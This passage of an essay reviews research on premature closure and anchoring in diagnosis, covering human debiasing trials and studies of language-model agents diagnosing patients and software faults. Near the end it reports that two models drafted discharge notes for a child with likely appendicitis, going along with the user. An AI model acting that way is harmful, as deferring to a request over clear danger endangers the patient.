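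Suppose, using invented numbers, that the lawyer's other signs make cirrhosis 12 times as likely as recurrent cancer, and the old operation multiplies the odds of cancer by four. The odds in favour of cirrhosis then drop from 12 to 1 to 3 to 1, and its probability falls from 0.92 to 0.75, without anyone making a mistake. If the other signs were less clear, the same shift would be enough to make the wrong diagnosis the more probable one.

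This accounts for much of the drop in the students' accuracy. It also means the experiment can't show how much of the drop was bias, because nobody worked out how much a perfect reasoner should have changed their judgment. In the invented example, a student who answered "recurrent cancer" would have given the old operation too much weight, but one who only became less sure of cirrhosis would have been right.

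As Norman acknowledges, Bayes' rule can't explain why the order of findings affects a diagnosis. Multiplying the odds by 12 and then dividing by four gives the same result as dividing first. A Bayesian program that had read the whole case would give the same answer wherever the distracting finding appeared, and nothing in the rule would make it skim the physical examination.

It is less clear how much there is left to explain. Norman calls the difference between the early and late versions small, and the difference in accuracy wasn't significant. Al Essa and colleagues compare reading time for each version with reading time for cases that had no distracting finding, but they don't report a direct comparison of early with late. The students' hurry might even have been partly reasonable, because reading on is worth less when time is short and the first screen seems to settle the matter. But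 this is true only if the early confidence is justified, and students who score 0.11 have little reason to be confident.

Norman and Al Essa's group both deny that premature closure is the root of a wrong diagnosis, so on either view the term describes the error without explaining it. Al Essa and colleagues call premature closure a consequence of the confidence that a doctor places in an early, biased diagnosis, although they didn't measure confidence in this experiment. Norman considers it a convenient label for the process by which a doctor reaches a wrong diagnosis.

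### Faulty habits or missing knowledge

People who blame reasoning habits can cite Graber's 100 cases. Croskerry and colleagues cite several other studies in which lack of knowledge was not a significant source of error. They also cite a large review of emergency departments for the US government, in which failures of judgement or decision-making figured in almost 90% of malpractice claims about diagnosis. However, they report that the review also lists inadequate knowledge among the sources of error, which weakens its support for blaming reasoning habits.

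Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, studied 108,019 emergency visits to US veterans' hospitals. Every patient had heart failure and was short of breath. Shortness of breath can be a symptom of heart failure, but also of a pulmonary embolism, a dangerous blood clot in the lungs. Before the doctor saw the patient, a nurse recorded the reason for the visit. The note mentioned heart failure in 4.1% of visits, and in the others it might just say "shortness of breath".

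After adjusting for differences between patients, Ly and colleagues found that doctors tested for a clot in 8.8% of visits when the note mentioned heart failure and in 13.4% when it didn't. When they did test, they started about 15 minutes later if the note mentioned heart failure. They diagnosed a clot in the emergency department in 0.08% of visits with the mention and 0.23% of those without it. But the share of patients diagnosed with a clot within 30 days was about the same in both groups, at 1.2% and 1.1%, so the clots were apparently there all along and doctors found them later.

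This result is harder to explain away than the student experiment. The note seems to have carried no information about the risk of a clot, so Norman's argument that a distracting finding is evidence doesn't obviously apply. Ignorance doesn't explain it well either, because the analysis in effect compared visits to the same doctor, who presumably knew as much about clots on one day as on another. But nurses didn't write the notes at random. Ly and colleagues can't rule out that patients who blamed their heart told the doctor so directly, or that the doctors saw signs missing from the records. They also think anchoring probably causes only a small share of delayed diagnoses.

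The evidence that knowledge matters comes from experiments that measure or change what doctors know. A week before the Dutch experiment with early distracting findings, Mamede's team tested the residents on the findings that separate each disease from its look-alikes. Residents who knew more of these findings did no better than the others on ordinary cases, but the distracting finding misled them less often. They spent as long as the others on the cases with a distracting finding and were equally confident, so extra deliberation doesn't explain their advantage.

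Knowledge also seems to protect against availability bias, the tendency to favour a diagnosis that comes easily to mind. In *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*, Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues (2020) first showed cases of certain diseases to 62 residents, then asked them to diagnose similar-looking cases of other diseases. Across four such cases, residents who knew less about the findings that distinguish the diseases wrongly gave the earlier disease 0.97 times on average, compared with 0.35 times for those who knew more.

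In those two experiments, the better-informed doctors may also have differed in some other way. *'Immunising' physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning* (Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues, 2020) dealt with this by randomly assigning 91 residents in Brazil to practise comparing look-alike diseases, either ones that cause jaundice or ones that cause chronic diarrhoea. A week later, the researchers tried to bias them. Residents who had practised on the relevant group of diseases scored 0.40 on the biased cases, compared with 0.24 for those who had practised on the other group.

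Both groups had done the same exercise, which included listing the evidence for and against each diagnosis. If the exercise had improved their general reasoning, it should have helped both groups equally, but only the relevant practice helped. I think this is the strongest single piece of evidence for the knowledge explanation, though it comes from written cases and a test one week later.

The two explanations are compatible. In one case collected by Graber and colleagues, a doctor wrongly diagnosed sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in a patient whose white blood cell count was high but stable because of a bone marrow disorder. Graber and colleagues classified this as a reasoning error because the doctor had overestimated what the blood count meant. In their study of availability bias, Mamede and colleagues reply that the doctor may have known about the disorder without knowing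 that it could look like this. If so, a gap in knowledge caused the reasoning error. They note that Graber's study attributed only about 3% of the errors to lack of knowledge, and they doubt that anyone can separate the two causes by looking back at a case.

This knowledge is quite narrow. It supplies the likelihoods in Bayes' rule, which are the probabilities of the findings under each diagnosis. A doctor without it can list many diagnoses and still have no way to choose between them. The language models in the gene-network study had much the same difficulty.

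### Labelling the bias after the outcome

Graber and colleagues studied only cases that had gone wrong, and they knew this when they looked for causes. Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017), in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, tested how much that kind of knowledge matters. They asked 37 physicians to read eight deliberately ambiguous accounts of a doctor working towards a diagnosis and to pick out the biases from a list. The physicians were well suited to the task because they came from a professional society devoted to improving diagnosis. For each physician, half of the accounts had an ending that implied the diagnosis was right, and the other half had one that implied it was wrong.

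The physicians reported an average of 1.75 biases per case when the ending implied a correct diagnosis and 3.45 when it implied an error. They also disagreed about which biases were present. Their agreement scores for individual biases ranged from 0.000 to 0.044, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

These results weaken the claim that premature closure is the leading cause of diagnostic error, insofar as that claim rests on reviewers who knew the diagnosis was wrong. They don't show that biases are imaginary, since disagreement is most likely in ambiguous cases, and the anchoring that Ly and colleagues found didn't depend on anyone's opinion of a doctor's reasoning. A collection of errors also leaves out the doctors who stop early and are right. Amoretti and Lalumera describe a rule by which doctors send a patient straight to the coronary care unit, without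 asking further questions, if a heart tracing shows a certain abnormality. This is good emergency medicine when the patient is having a heart attack, but a reviewer might well call the same decision premature closure if the abnormality had some other cause.

Anyone who reads an agent's failed trajectory and marks the step where the agent "closed too early" faces the same risk. It would be safer to hide the outcome from the reader and mix in successful runs, some of which may have stopped just as early. It would also help to define closure by a count, such as how many candidate causes the agent tested before it acted. Al Essa and colleagues' reading times have this advantage, because the software recorded them in the same way whether the students' answers were right or wrong.

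## Which debiasing interventions reduce diagnostic error in people?

A debiasing intervention is training, a tool or an instruction meant to reduce a systematic error of judgement. Researchers have tried dozens of them on doctors and medical students, usually by giving them written cases and counting correct diagnoses. On average, the interventions help a little. Those that supply information about the relevant diseases tend to do better than those that only tell people to think harder.

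### How large is the average benefit?

Studies score diagnoses on different scales, so reviewers convert each result to a common unit before averaging. A widely used unit, Hedges' g, expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations, which measure how much individual scores vary:

$$g = \left(1 - \frac{3}{4(n_1+n_2)-9}\right)\frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{s}$$

$\bar{x}_1$ is the average score with the intervention, $\bar{x}_2$ is the average without it, $s$ is the standard deviation within the groups, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of people in the two groups. Small studies tend to overestimate the effect slightly, and the factor in brackets corrects for this.

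*Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (Staal, Hooftman and colleagues, 2022) pooled 29 experiments on tools that people can use while making a diagnosis. The results varied widely, but they were more consistent without the three studies that let people train with the tool before the test. Without those studies, the pooled effect size (g) was 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.29).

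A g of 0.20 would mean one more correct diagnosis in every 20 cases for the medical students in *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* (Lambe, Hevey and Kelly, 2018). They were asked to diagnose four cases, and their scores, from 0 to 1, had a standard deviation of about 0.25, so a g of 0.20 would be a gain of 0.05.

Guided reflection, a set procedure for listing the evidence for and against several diagnoses, has a better average effect. Prakash, Sladek and Schuwirth (2019), in *Interventions to improve diagnostic decision making*, put its effect size at 0.38 (0.23 to 0.52), which for the same students would be nearly one more correct diagnosis in ten. They reviewed 44 studies of various interventions, but because of flaws in the methods they could pool only the studies of reflection. They included nothing published after 2016, so their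 average omits some disappointing later trials, including the one by Lambe and colleagues.

Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025) found in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* that debiasing training reduced bias among students in general, with an effect size (g) of 0.26 (0.14 to 0.39). This measures how often people commit a bias on a test, not how often they reach a correct diagnosis. They rated every study as having an unclear or high risk of bias, meaning design flaws that could distort its result. They also found some risk that unsuccessful trials had gone unpublished, so the true effect could well be smaller.

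### Teaching people about biases

The most direct approach is to teach doctors about common biases in a lecture or workshop, with examples and practice cases designed to trigger those biases. Knowing about a bias such as anchoring is meant to help a doctor notice it before it leads to a wrong diagnosis.

Norman, Monteiro and colleagues (2016), in *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning*, judge that teaching people about biases is ineffective at reducing errors. Tung and Melchiorre (2022), in *Debiasing and Educational Interventions in Medical Diagnosis*, are more favourable, because six of the eight studies they classed as teaching about biases reported better diagnostic accuracy. But that count doesn't show how large the improvements were. The eight also include the Brazilian experiment, in which residents practised comparing look-alike diseases but weren't taught to recognise biases.

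At least one trial is encouraging. Hartigan and colleagues describe a randomised experiment that taught mental health professionals about cognitive errors and ways to counter them, with the aim of improving the diagnosis of bipolar disorder in children. Afterwards, the professionals made fewer mistakes than a comparison group on written cases that tested for those errors. Because the test closely matched the teaching, the result provides little evidence about whether they would catch other errors in other patients.

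In their report on the Brazilian experiment, Mamede and colleagues say that, across the wider research, courses made doctors more aware of biases but didn't change diagnostic error rates where researchers measured them. Medical schools still teach the subject. *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing* (Ginsburg, 2025) describes the research as mixed but leaning towards a benefit, and presents a lecture for first-year residents.

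Noticing a bias is probably harder than it seems in a lecture. In an experiment by Zwaan and colleagues, members of a professional society for better diagnosis could hardly agree on which biases another doctor had shown in a written case. A resident trying to catch their own bias in the middle of a shift has even less information.

### Cognitive forcing

A cognitive forcing strategy is a specific step that a doctor takes when a known reasoning error may occur. For example, a doctor who has found one fracture on an X-ray deliberately looks for a second injury. This step is meant to counter search satisficing, a form of premature closure in which people stop looking once they have found something.

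Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues (2014), in *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*, taught final-year medical students in Canada to use these strategies in a 90-minute seminar on search satisficing and availability bias. The students practised on cases, got feedback, and were told that each bias can occur in many settings. More than three weeks later, they took an ordinary exam with six test cases hidden in it. Two cases had a second diagnosis to find, two had an uncommon diagnosis that looked like a common one, and two had only one diagnosis, to identify students who searched too much.

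Of the 145 trained students, 52% looked for the second diagnosis, compared with 48% of the 46 untrained students. In both groups, 45% recognised the uncommon diagnosis. None of the differences was statistically significant. When there was no second diagnosis, 64% of the trained students and 77% of the untrained students named one anyway.

That last result suggests that telling people to keep looking has a drawback. These students already tended to find a second problem whether or not it existed, so they needed a way to tell a real one from an imaginary one.

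The trial by Sherbino and colleagues was limited because it assigned whole groups of students by date instead of at random, and it had too few participants to reliably detect a difference smaller than about 20 percentage points. Sherbino and colleagues also suggest that novices may already reason slowly and deliberately, in which case a strategy for interrupting fast thinking would have little effect on them.

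### The SLOW trial

In *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019) tested a tool that doctors would use during a case, so they wouldn't have to remember a seminar. The word SLOW is a reminder to slow down, and each letter stands for a prompt. S is for "Sure?", L is for looking again at what is lacking and what links the findings, O is for considering the opposite, and W is for the worst-case scenario.

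Volunteers, from medical students to senior doctors, worked through ten short cases online, nearly all on their own time and unobserved. O'Sullivan and Schofield had written each case to provoke a particular bias. A program randomly assigned half the volunteers to use SLOW. They read a short introduction to it and, after each case, had to complete a checklist based on its four letters before moving on. A timer counted up on the screen to create some pressure, but there was no time limit.

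Volunteers who used the SLOW checklist got an average of 2.8 of the ten cases right, compared with 3.1 for those who didn't. They took 1,472 seconds in total, compared with 1,359, but that difference could be due to chance, so the checklist apparently didn't slow people down. O'Sullivan and Schofield wonder whether the volunteers simply clicked through it.

The results exclude about three quarters of the 300 people who started. Most of those excluded had quit after one or two questions, and others had rushed through or typed nonsense. That left roughly 75 people, far short of the 168 O'Sullivan and Schofield had planned for. Even so, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.94 fewer correct cases to 0.45 more, which excludes the ten-percentage-point gain they had hoped for (one case in ten). This isn't conclusive, because the people who finished may not be typical.

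The researchers also interviewed 20 other students and doctors in Edinburgh, who thought aloud as they worked through the cases. A quarter of them worked without the tool and the rest used it. Users liked the tool and felt that it made them more thoughtful and accurate, and the researchers agreed. They saw people return to the start of a case and reconsider it. Some kept a wrong diagnosis but added precautions to the treatment plan, which would be a benefit that a count of correct diagnoses misses.

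But these impressions are weak evidence, because the interviewers knew who was using the tool, had designed it themselves, and had known some of the participants for years. O'Sullivan and Schofield acknowledge that their own confirmation bias might tempt them to explain away the trial. They don't recommend SLOW for clinical practice.

People can easily feel more careful without being more accurate, because they naturally take effort, such as filling in four prompts, as a sign of quality. A doctor who doesn't know what would distinguish two diseases may ask "what else could it be?" and end with the same answer and a stronger sense of having checked it.

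### Checklists of possible diagnoses

SLOW is a general checklist that uses the same prompts for every patient. A differential diagnosis checklist lists the conditions that can cause a particular symptom. In *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021) compared giving people such a list with asking them to come up with their own.

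Ninety medical students in Berlin diagnosed six simulated patients who were short of breath. They watched a video of each patient and could then order any of 30 tests. One group only gave a final diagnosis. Another wrote down every diagnosis they considered along the way and ranked them at the end. The remaining students did the same with a list of 17 possible diagnoses, which contained the right one for only half the cases. The researchers told them that the right diagnosis might be missing.

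| What students had | Right diagnosis on the student's own list | Final diagnosis right | Confidence (10 to 100) | Minutes per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No list | – | 0.49 | 59 | 2:59 |
| Instruction to write their own list | 0.69 | 0.53 | 65 | 3:28 |
| Checklist that contained the answer | 0.89 | 0.75 | 73 | 3:52 |
| Checklist that lacked the answer | 0.66 | 0.43 | 68 | 4:20 |

Only the checklist that contained the answer improved accuracy significantly. Writing one's own list barely helped, and the drop from 0.49 to 0.43 may be due to chance. After adjusting for case difficulty, the researchers found that the checklist without the answer raised students' confidence about as much as the one with it. The SLOW trial showed the same gap between feeling and accuracy, but here the researchers measured both in the same people.

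Kämmer and colleagues doubt the overall value of such checklists because no list can contain everything, but their own averages are more encouraging. If a checklist raises accuracy by 0.26 when it contains the correct diagnosis and lowers it by 0.06 when it doesn't, it raises average accuracy as long as it contains the correct diagnosis in at least about one case in five. However, the diagnoses missing from a list are likely to be rare ones, which doctors are already apt to miss, and the checklist would make doctors more confident when they missed them.

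Neither the checklists nor the instruction changed how many tests students ordered or how relevant the tests were. Students ordered more than 20 of the 30 tests in every condition, so a longer list of possible diagnoses could not have added many tests. Doctors might behave differently if each test took time or cost them money.

Other trials of checklists had mixed results. *Why verifying diagnostic decisions with a checklist can help* cites earlier experiments in which clinicians made fewer errors reading heart tracings and examining heart valves when they used a checklist to review a diagnosis they had already made. In *Diagnostic Errors*, a study of trainees in oral and facial surgery, differential diagnosis checklists made no significant difference.

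### Guided reflection

Guided reflection takes more work than a checklist. In the usual procedure, as Lambe and colleagues describe it, the doctor writes down the first diagnosis that comes to mind, goes back to the case, and lists the findings for and against it. The doctor then names alternative diagnoses, lists the evidence for and against each, ranks them all and makes a final choice.

Mamede, van Gog and colleagues (2010), in *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy*, tested reflection against an availability bias they had induced. Thirty-six medical residents in Rotterdam first judged whether the diagnoses given for six cases were right. They then quickly diagnosed eight new cases, four of which resembled earlier ones but had different causes. Second-year residents averaged 1.55 out of 4 on the look-alike cases and 2.19 on the others, and they often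 gave the diagnosis they had just seen. Their score on the look-alike cases rose to 2.03 when they rediagnosed them using reflection.

The first-year residents showed no such bias, since they scored higher on the look-alike cases (2.03) than on the others (1.42). Reflection raised their score too, to 2.31, so it may improve answers generally instead of undoing a particular bias. Everyone also saw the look-alike cases twice, and the second reading might have helped by itself.

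Ten years later, *Think Twice* (Mamede, Hautz and colleagues, 2020) tested that possibility on 167 physicians who had just taken the Swiss board exam in internal medicine. Each physician quickly diagnosed eight difficult cases, then returned to each case to give a final diagnosis. One group got no further instructions. Depending on their group, the others had to write down findings that supported their first diagnosis, findings that contradicted it, or both.

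| Instruction for the second look | First diagnosis | Final diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| List supporting findings | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| List contradicting findings | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| List both | 0.19 | 0.25 |

Accuracy rose from 0.22 to 0.26 overall, and the improvement didn't differ significantly between the groups. Mamede and colleagues had expected contradicting evidence to be especially useful, because it should stop physicians from fixing on their first impression. The physicians who looked for supporting evidence improved the most, though this could be chance. None of the groups had to name and test alternative diagnoses, so the experiment covers only part of the procedure. But it suggests that some of the benefit credited to reflection comes from reading the case again.

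Lambe and colleagues randomly assigned 186 medical students to give a first impression, reflect on two alternatives, or reflect on six. Students who gave only a first impression were right 47% of the time. Those who reflected chose the right final diagnosis 42% of the time with two alternatives and 41% with six, although it appeared among their answers about 70% of the time. Reflection led students to change 30 wrong diagnoses to right ones and 40 right diagnoses to wrong ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

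Part of the jump to 70% is trivial, since anyone allowed to name several diseases is more likely to name the right one. Still, the students in Dublin, like those in Berlin who wrote their own lists, often thought of the right diagnosis and then passed it over. Telling people to consider more causes can keep them from overlooking the right one, but it doesn't help them choose it.

A procedure that helps during an experiment may not become a habit. In *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis*, general practice residents studied worked examples of reflection and explained the procedure on video. When they diagnosed new cases one to three weeks later, without a reminder, they mentioned no more contradicting evidence than a control group and were no more accurate.

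### Teaching the features that separate look-alikes

The 2020 Brazilian experiment targeted the choice of diagnosis itself. Residents who practised on the relevant group of diseases resisted a later attempt to bias them. The training took two hours and had two parts.

In the first part, residents diagnosed each written case and then filled in a table of alternative diagnoses. For each disease, they listed the findings for it, the findings against it, and the expected findings that were absent. They underlined findings that several diseases shared and circled those that belonged to only one. They then wrote down the discriminating features, the findings that would help them decide. In the second part, they compared their tables with those of four specialists and marked the discriminating features they had overlooked.

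This resembles guided reflection, but the specialists' tables gave the residents information they may not have had, and nobody told the residents to reflect during the later test.

The training helped only on cases where the researchers had tried to induce a bias. On the other cases, trained residents scored 0.36 and untrained ones 0.41, a difference that wasn't significant. Mamede and colleagues don't know how long the benefit lasts and expect that doctors would need repeated sessions. They also think experienced doctors might gain less, because they probably know more of these features already.

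The need for knowledge also helps explain why reflection works for some people and fails for others. In their Rotterdam study of availability bias, Mamede and colleagues found that residents spent slightly longer on cases that resembled a disease they had just seen. Residents who knew few discriminating features averaged 79 seconds and those who knew more averaged 80, but the better-informed residents gave the misleading diagnosis much less often. Both groups seem to have noticed a difficulty, but only the better-informed residents knew enough to resolve it. The study didn't test guided reflection directly, so a written procedure might still help less-informed doctors to some extent, but the results give little reason to expect that extra time alone would.

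### Considering the opposite

The O in SLOW comes from older psychology research. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) proposed that several biases arise because people fail to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. They ran one experiment on how people judge new evidence about a social issue and another on how people test an impression of someone's personality. Prompting people to consider the opposite corrected their judgements more than telling them to be fair and unbiased did. Asking people to imagine the opposite result probably worked better because it gave them a specific task rather than only a goal.

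The technique can also weaken the effect of an anchor. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) gave experts a starting value, the anchor, and asked some of them to list arguments against it. Those experts' estimates stayed less close to the anchor than the other experts' did. Mussweiler and colleagues argue that an anchor brings supporting facts to mind, and that searching for counterarguments brings other facts to mind as well.

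In 1995 the psychologists Edward Hirt and Keith Markman asked some people to explain one possible outcome of an event and others to explain two. People who explained two outcomes made less biased predictions. The second outcome didn't have to be the opposite of the first, but it had to be plausible. Considering a plausible alternative suits diagnosis better than "consider the opposite" does, because a diagnosis usually has several plausible alternatives and no opposite.

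### When more alternatives backfire

Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) showed in *When Debiasing Backfires* that considering more alternatives can be counterproductive. They studied hindsight bias, the tendency to think, once an outcome is known, that it was likely all along.

Students read about an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some learned who had won and had to list either two or ten ways the other side could have won. They then estimated how likely the actual outcome had been, as if they didn't know who had won.

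| What students knew and did | Estimated probability of the actual outcome |
|---|---|
| Didn't know the outcome | 48% |
| Knew it, listed nothing | 58% |
| Knew it, listed two alternatives | 54% |
| Knew it, listed ten alternatives | 68% |

Students asked for ten alternatives listed almost nine on average, but they ended up more convinced that the war could only have gone one way. They also found the task much harder than students asked for two. Sanna and colleagues think people take this difficulty as a sign that there are few good alternatives. A follow-up, *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, supports this. Listing 12 alternatives strengthened hindsight bias unless people attributed the difficulty to their own lack of knowledge, in which case the trend reversed.

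Listing two alternatives didn't significantly reduce the bias either, so this isn't evidence that a short list works. The backfire also didn't appear among the medical students in Dublin. Lambe and colleagues had worried that asking students for six alternatives would make them more confident in their first diagnosis, but their confidence changed no more than that of students asked for two. The students asked for six came up with only three on average, which may have spared them the struggle of listing more. Asking for two or three plausible alternatives seems sensible, mainly because neither experiment gives a reason to ask for more.

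### The analysis of competing hypotheses

Richards Heuer, who worked for the CIA, developed the analysis of competing hypotheses, a procedure similar to differential diagnosis, to keep intelligence analysts from gathering support for a favourite explanation. The analyst draws a table with the hypotheses along the top and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis. Evidence that fits every hypothesis doesn't help choose between them. The analyst prefers the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, even if another has more evidence for it.

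This resembles Bayes' rule but uses ticks and crosses instead of probabilities, so a finding that is slightly surprising under a hypothesis can count as much as one that nearly rules it out.

The few tests of the method are not encouraging. In 2018 David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami asked intelligence analysts to judge the probabilities of several hypotheses from given evidence. Analysts who had just trained in the method were better at assessing which information was useful than colleagues who used no particular method, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate. A later analysis of written records from 50 analysts showed that the trained ones hadn't followed all the steps, and found mixed evidence that the method reduced confirmation bias.

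Adjusting the analysts' probabilities afterwards did help. Mandel and colleagues made each analyst's probabilities add up properly, then averaged them across analysts, which cut the average error by 61%. Like the medical students, the analysts could carry out much of a sensible procedure and still go wrong at the last step, combining the evidence into a judgement.

### From written cases to patients

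Nearly all of this evidence comes from written or simulated cases. None of the 17 studies that Tung and Melchiorre reviewed examined diagnostic decisions in a real clinical environment or reported a long-term follow-up. Only 30 of the 1,530 participants were attending physicians, who are fully trained and responsible for patients.

Using written cases could distort the results in either direction. A written case usually presents all the relevant findings, so a doctor who takes a second look can find what they missed. With a real patient, a wrong first diagnosis may keep the doctor from asking the question or ordering the test that would correct it. Bias could therefore do more harm in practice, and rereading the notes could help less. On the other hand, researchers often choose unusually hard cases, and a real patient may come back or get a second opinion.

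Another problem is that reflection takes time. In an editorial on the 2010 experiment, the physicians Stephen Pauker and John Wong wrote that reflection "must be applied selectively to be practical" (quoted in AuntMinnieEurope's *More seasoned doctors may make more diagnostic errors*, 2010). Doctors would need to know which cases require it, and a doctor who has settled on a diagnosis too early is unlikely to think the case needs more reflection.

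Staal and colleagues nevertheless consider the average gain clinically important and think hospitals could use reasoning tools routinely. That is reasonable for a tool that takes a minute and supplies relevant content, such as a list of the dangerous causes of breathlessness. The case is weaker for general reminders to slow down or beware of bias, given the results from Sherbino's seminar and SLOW. Guided reflection falls between the two. It has the best pooled result, but part of that may come from simply taking a second look, and *Educational strategies in the health professions to mitigate cognitive and implicit bias* cites an experiment on dengue fever in which reflection couldn't always correct errors caused by availability bias. A doctor who still can't decide between two diagnoses after reflecting would probably do better to look up how they differ, or ask a knowledgeable colleague,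 than to review the same findings again.

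## Do agents commit to one cause too early, or misread the evidence they have?

An agent that blames the wrong cause may have stopped considering others too soon, or it may have misread evidence that was enough to identify the right one. These faults need different remedies, because telling an agent to keep looking won't help if it already has the evidence it needs but can't interpret it.

The two failures should also leave different trajectories. If the agent in the failing test suite example decides too early that its own edit is the cause, it would probably list few alternatives and run few tests before it starts changing the setting. It would probably do better if its scaffold made it keep investigating. An agent that misreads evidence might restore the old file, see the suite fail again and still blame its edit. Its trajectory would contain a discriminating test, one whose expected result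 differs between candidate causes, followed by the wrong answer. Extra tests would help this agent less than an explanation of what each result implies.

In practice, committing too early and misreading evidence overlap. An agent may ignore the failure with the old file because it has already decided its edit is to blame, or because it never worked out that the old file would pass if the edit were the cause. An agent can also consider several causes and search for a long time without finding the evidence.

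### Distracting details and missing answers

*Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making* (Schmidt, Rotgans and Mamede, 2024), an early comparison of a language model with doctors, tested ChatGPT on written cases from five earlier experiments with 265 Dutch medical residents. Some cases contained a salient distracting finding. For instance, one patient with stomach cancer smoked, took anti-inflammatory painkillers and had a father with a stomach ulcer, all of which suggest an ulcer. When such details came at the beginning of a case, the residents' accuracy fell from 0.54 to 0.39 and ChatGPT 4.0's fell from 0.58 to 0.25.

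In two of the experiments, the residents had instead seen a look-alike disease beforehand. This lowered their accuracy by about 15 percentage points. ChatGPT's accuracy didn't change, even when Schmidt and colleagues told it in one of these experiments to diagnose the new cases with the earlier task in mind.

Norman argues that a distracting finding is also evidence. This predicts much of the pattern, since a father's ulcer is evidence about the patient and another patient's disease isn't. ChatGPT may still have given the details too much weight. Its accuracy also fell, from 0.67 to 0.50 in one experiment, when the case described the patient as disruptive, which doesn't suggest any particular disease. But ChatGPT received each case whole and had to answer with only a diagnosis, so it couldn't have ended a search too early.

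Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, tested commitment more directly. They took 250 questions from MedQA, a collection in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and removed the correct option from each. The instructions allowed models to abstain if no option was appropriate. Five models still chose an answer in between 55% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 81% (Claude Opus 4.7) of cases. Results on a second set of medical questions were almost identical.

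A model that picks an option here has committed when it shouldn't have. It is less clear that it committed too early, since the question contained all the information it would get. It might also have misjudged how well the option fitted the patient. Exam questions nearly always have a right answer, so a model that has learned this will tend to pick an option.

The same researchers looked at open-ended health questions. When a question lacked necessary context but gave no sign of danger, models answered too readily in 73 to 96% of cases. When it suggested an emergency, they did so in only 5 to 36%, so they could hold back if the text contained the right cue. In one example without such a cue, a patient describes recurring hand tremors, and Grok 3 lists possible causes in detail and gives some interim advice before recommending follow-up. Handler and colleagues treat this as premature closure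 because the model had too little information to advise on. Doctors use that term for settling on one diagnosis too early, so a reply that keeps several causes open is closer to the opposite. The study's rates measure how readily models answer, which is broader than settling on one cause.

Sometimes a model takes a bad action after diagnosing correctly. In one case, a user asked for discharge notes for a five-year-old with strong signs of appendicitis. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 went along with the discharge, even in some replies that named appendicitis as the leading diagnosis. In those replies the models did as the user asked, and neither committing to one cause too early nor misreading the evidence explains the failure.

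### Do agents stop searching too soon?

Agents that have to gather their own evidence provide a better test. Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar (2025), in *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran six models on medical cases in two ways. When the models had to ask for each finding and order each test, their first-choice diagnosis was right in 16 to 35% of cases. When they received all the information at once, it was right in 47 to 69%. Many of their errors therefore came from information they hadn't obtained. But ordering too few tests doesn't fully explain the errors, because the models also ordered excessive or irrelevant ones. Even with all the information, the best model got about three cases in ten wrong.

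In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) presented 20 complex blood cancer cases to 32 models, each case over three rounds. The average number of requests for information fell from 7.5 in the first round to 1.8 in the last, when models obtained only 26% of the available information. Of the 323 first-round diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right, 212 (65.6%) were still not fully right at the end.

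That looks like anchoring, but the last round also demanded a more exact answer. About half of the 307 diagnoses that were right in the first round no longer earned full marks in the last, mostly because the model kept the right disease but didn't specify its subtype. Models also varied widely in how often they corrected early errors. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its errors, while Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of 14. Sticking with the first answer therefore doesn't seem to be inherent to language models.

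The models that obtained more of the available information were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.69. This may be because better models both ask more questions and reason better about the answers. If so, making a weak model ask more questions wouldn't make it as accurate as a strong one.

*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on diagnosing faults in two cloud applications. GPT-5 then labelled about 3,000 of the trajectories for 16 kinds of reasoning failure. Anchoring, defined as fixing on one hypothesis too soon and neglecting the alternatives, was among the four clearest predictors of a wrong answer. The others were stalled progress, arbitrary selection of evidence and failure to update a belief. When any one of the four was present, a correct diagnosis was at least 45% less likely.

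Anchoring may not have caused those errors, since a hard fault could produce both the anchoring and the wrong answer. The study also doesn't show that anchoring matters more than misreading. Each run listed three hypotheses, and Riddell and colleagues counted the run as correct if any of them was right and as containing a misreading if any of them contained one. A run with a correct first hypothesis and a mistake in its third would therefore count as both. One kind of misreading, blaming the component that only showed the symptom, even appeared to be associated with better answers.

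*DistDebug-Bench* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 120 real bugs from 11 distributed systems, which are programs that run across many machines. The agent receives a report of the failure and the code from before the fix, and has to name the blocks of code responsible, not just the faulty component. Many agents found a plausible explanation near the symptom and kept elaborating it, which the researchers call tunnel vision.

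To measure how often agents revise their first hypothesis, Jiang and colleagues counted a run as a "late recovery" if the files in its final diagnosis weren't among the first two source files the agent opened. Only 26 of 124 runs (21.0%) were late recoveries, including 9 of the 80 successful runs. They conclude that agents rarely revise their first hypothesis. But the same counts are also evidence against this, because the other 17 late recoveries must have come from the 44 unsuccessful runs. In 39% of the failures, then, the agent moved on from the first two files and was still wrong, while most of the successful agents had started with the right files.

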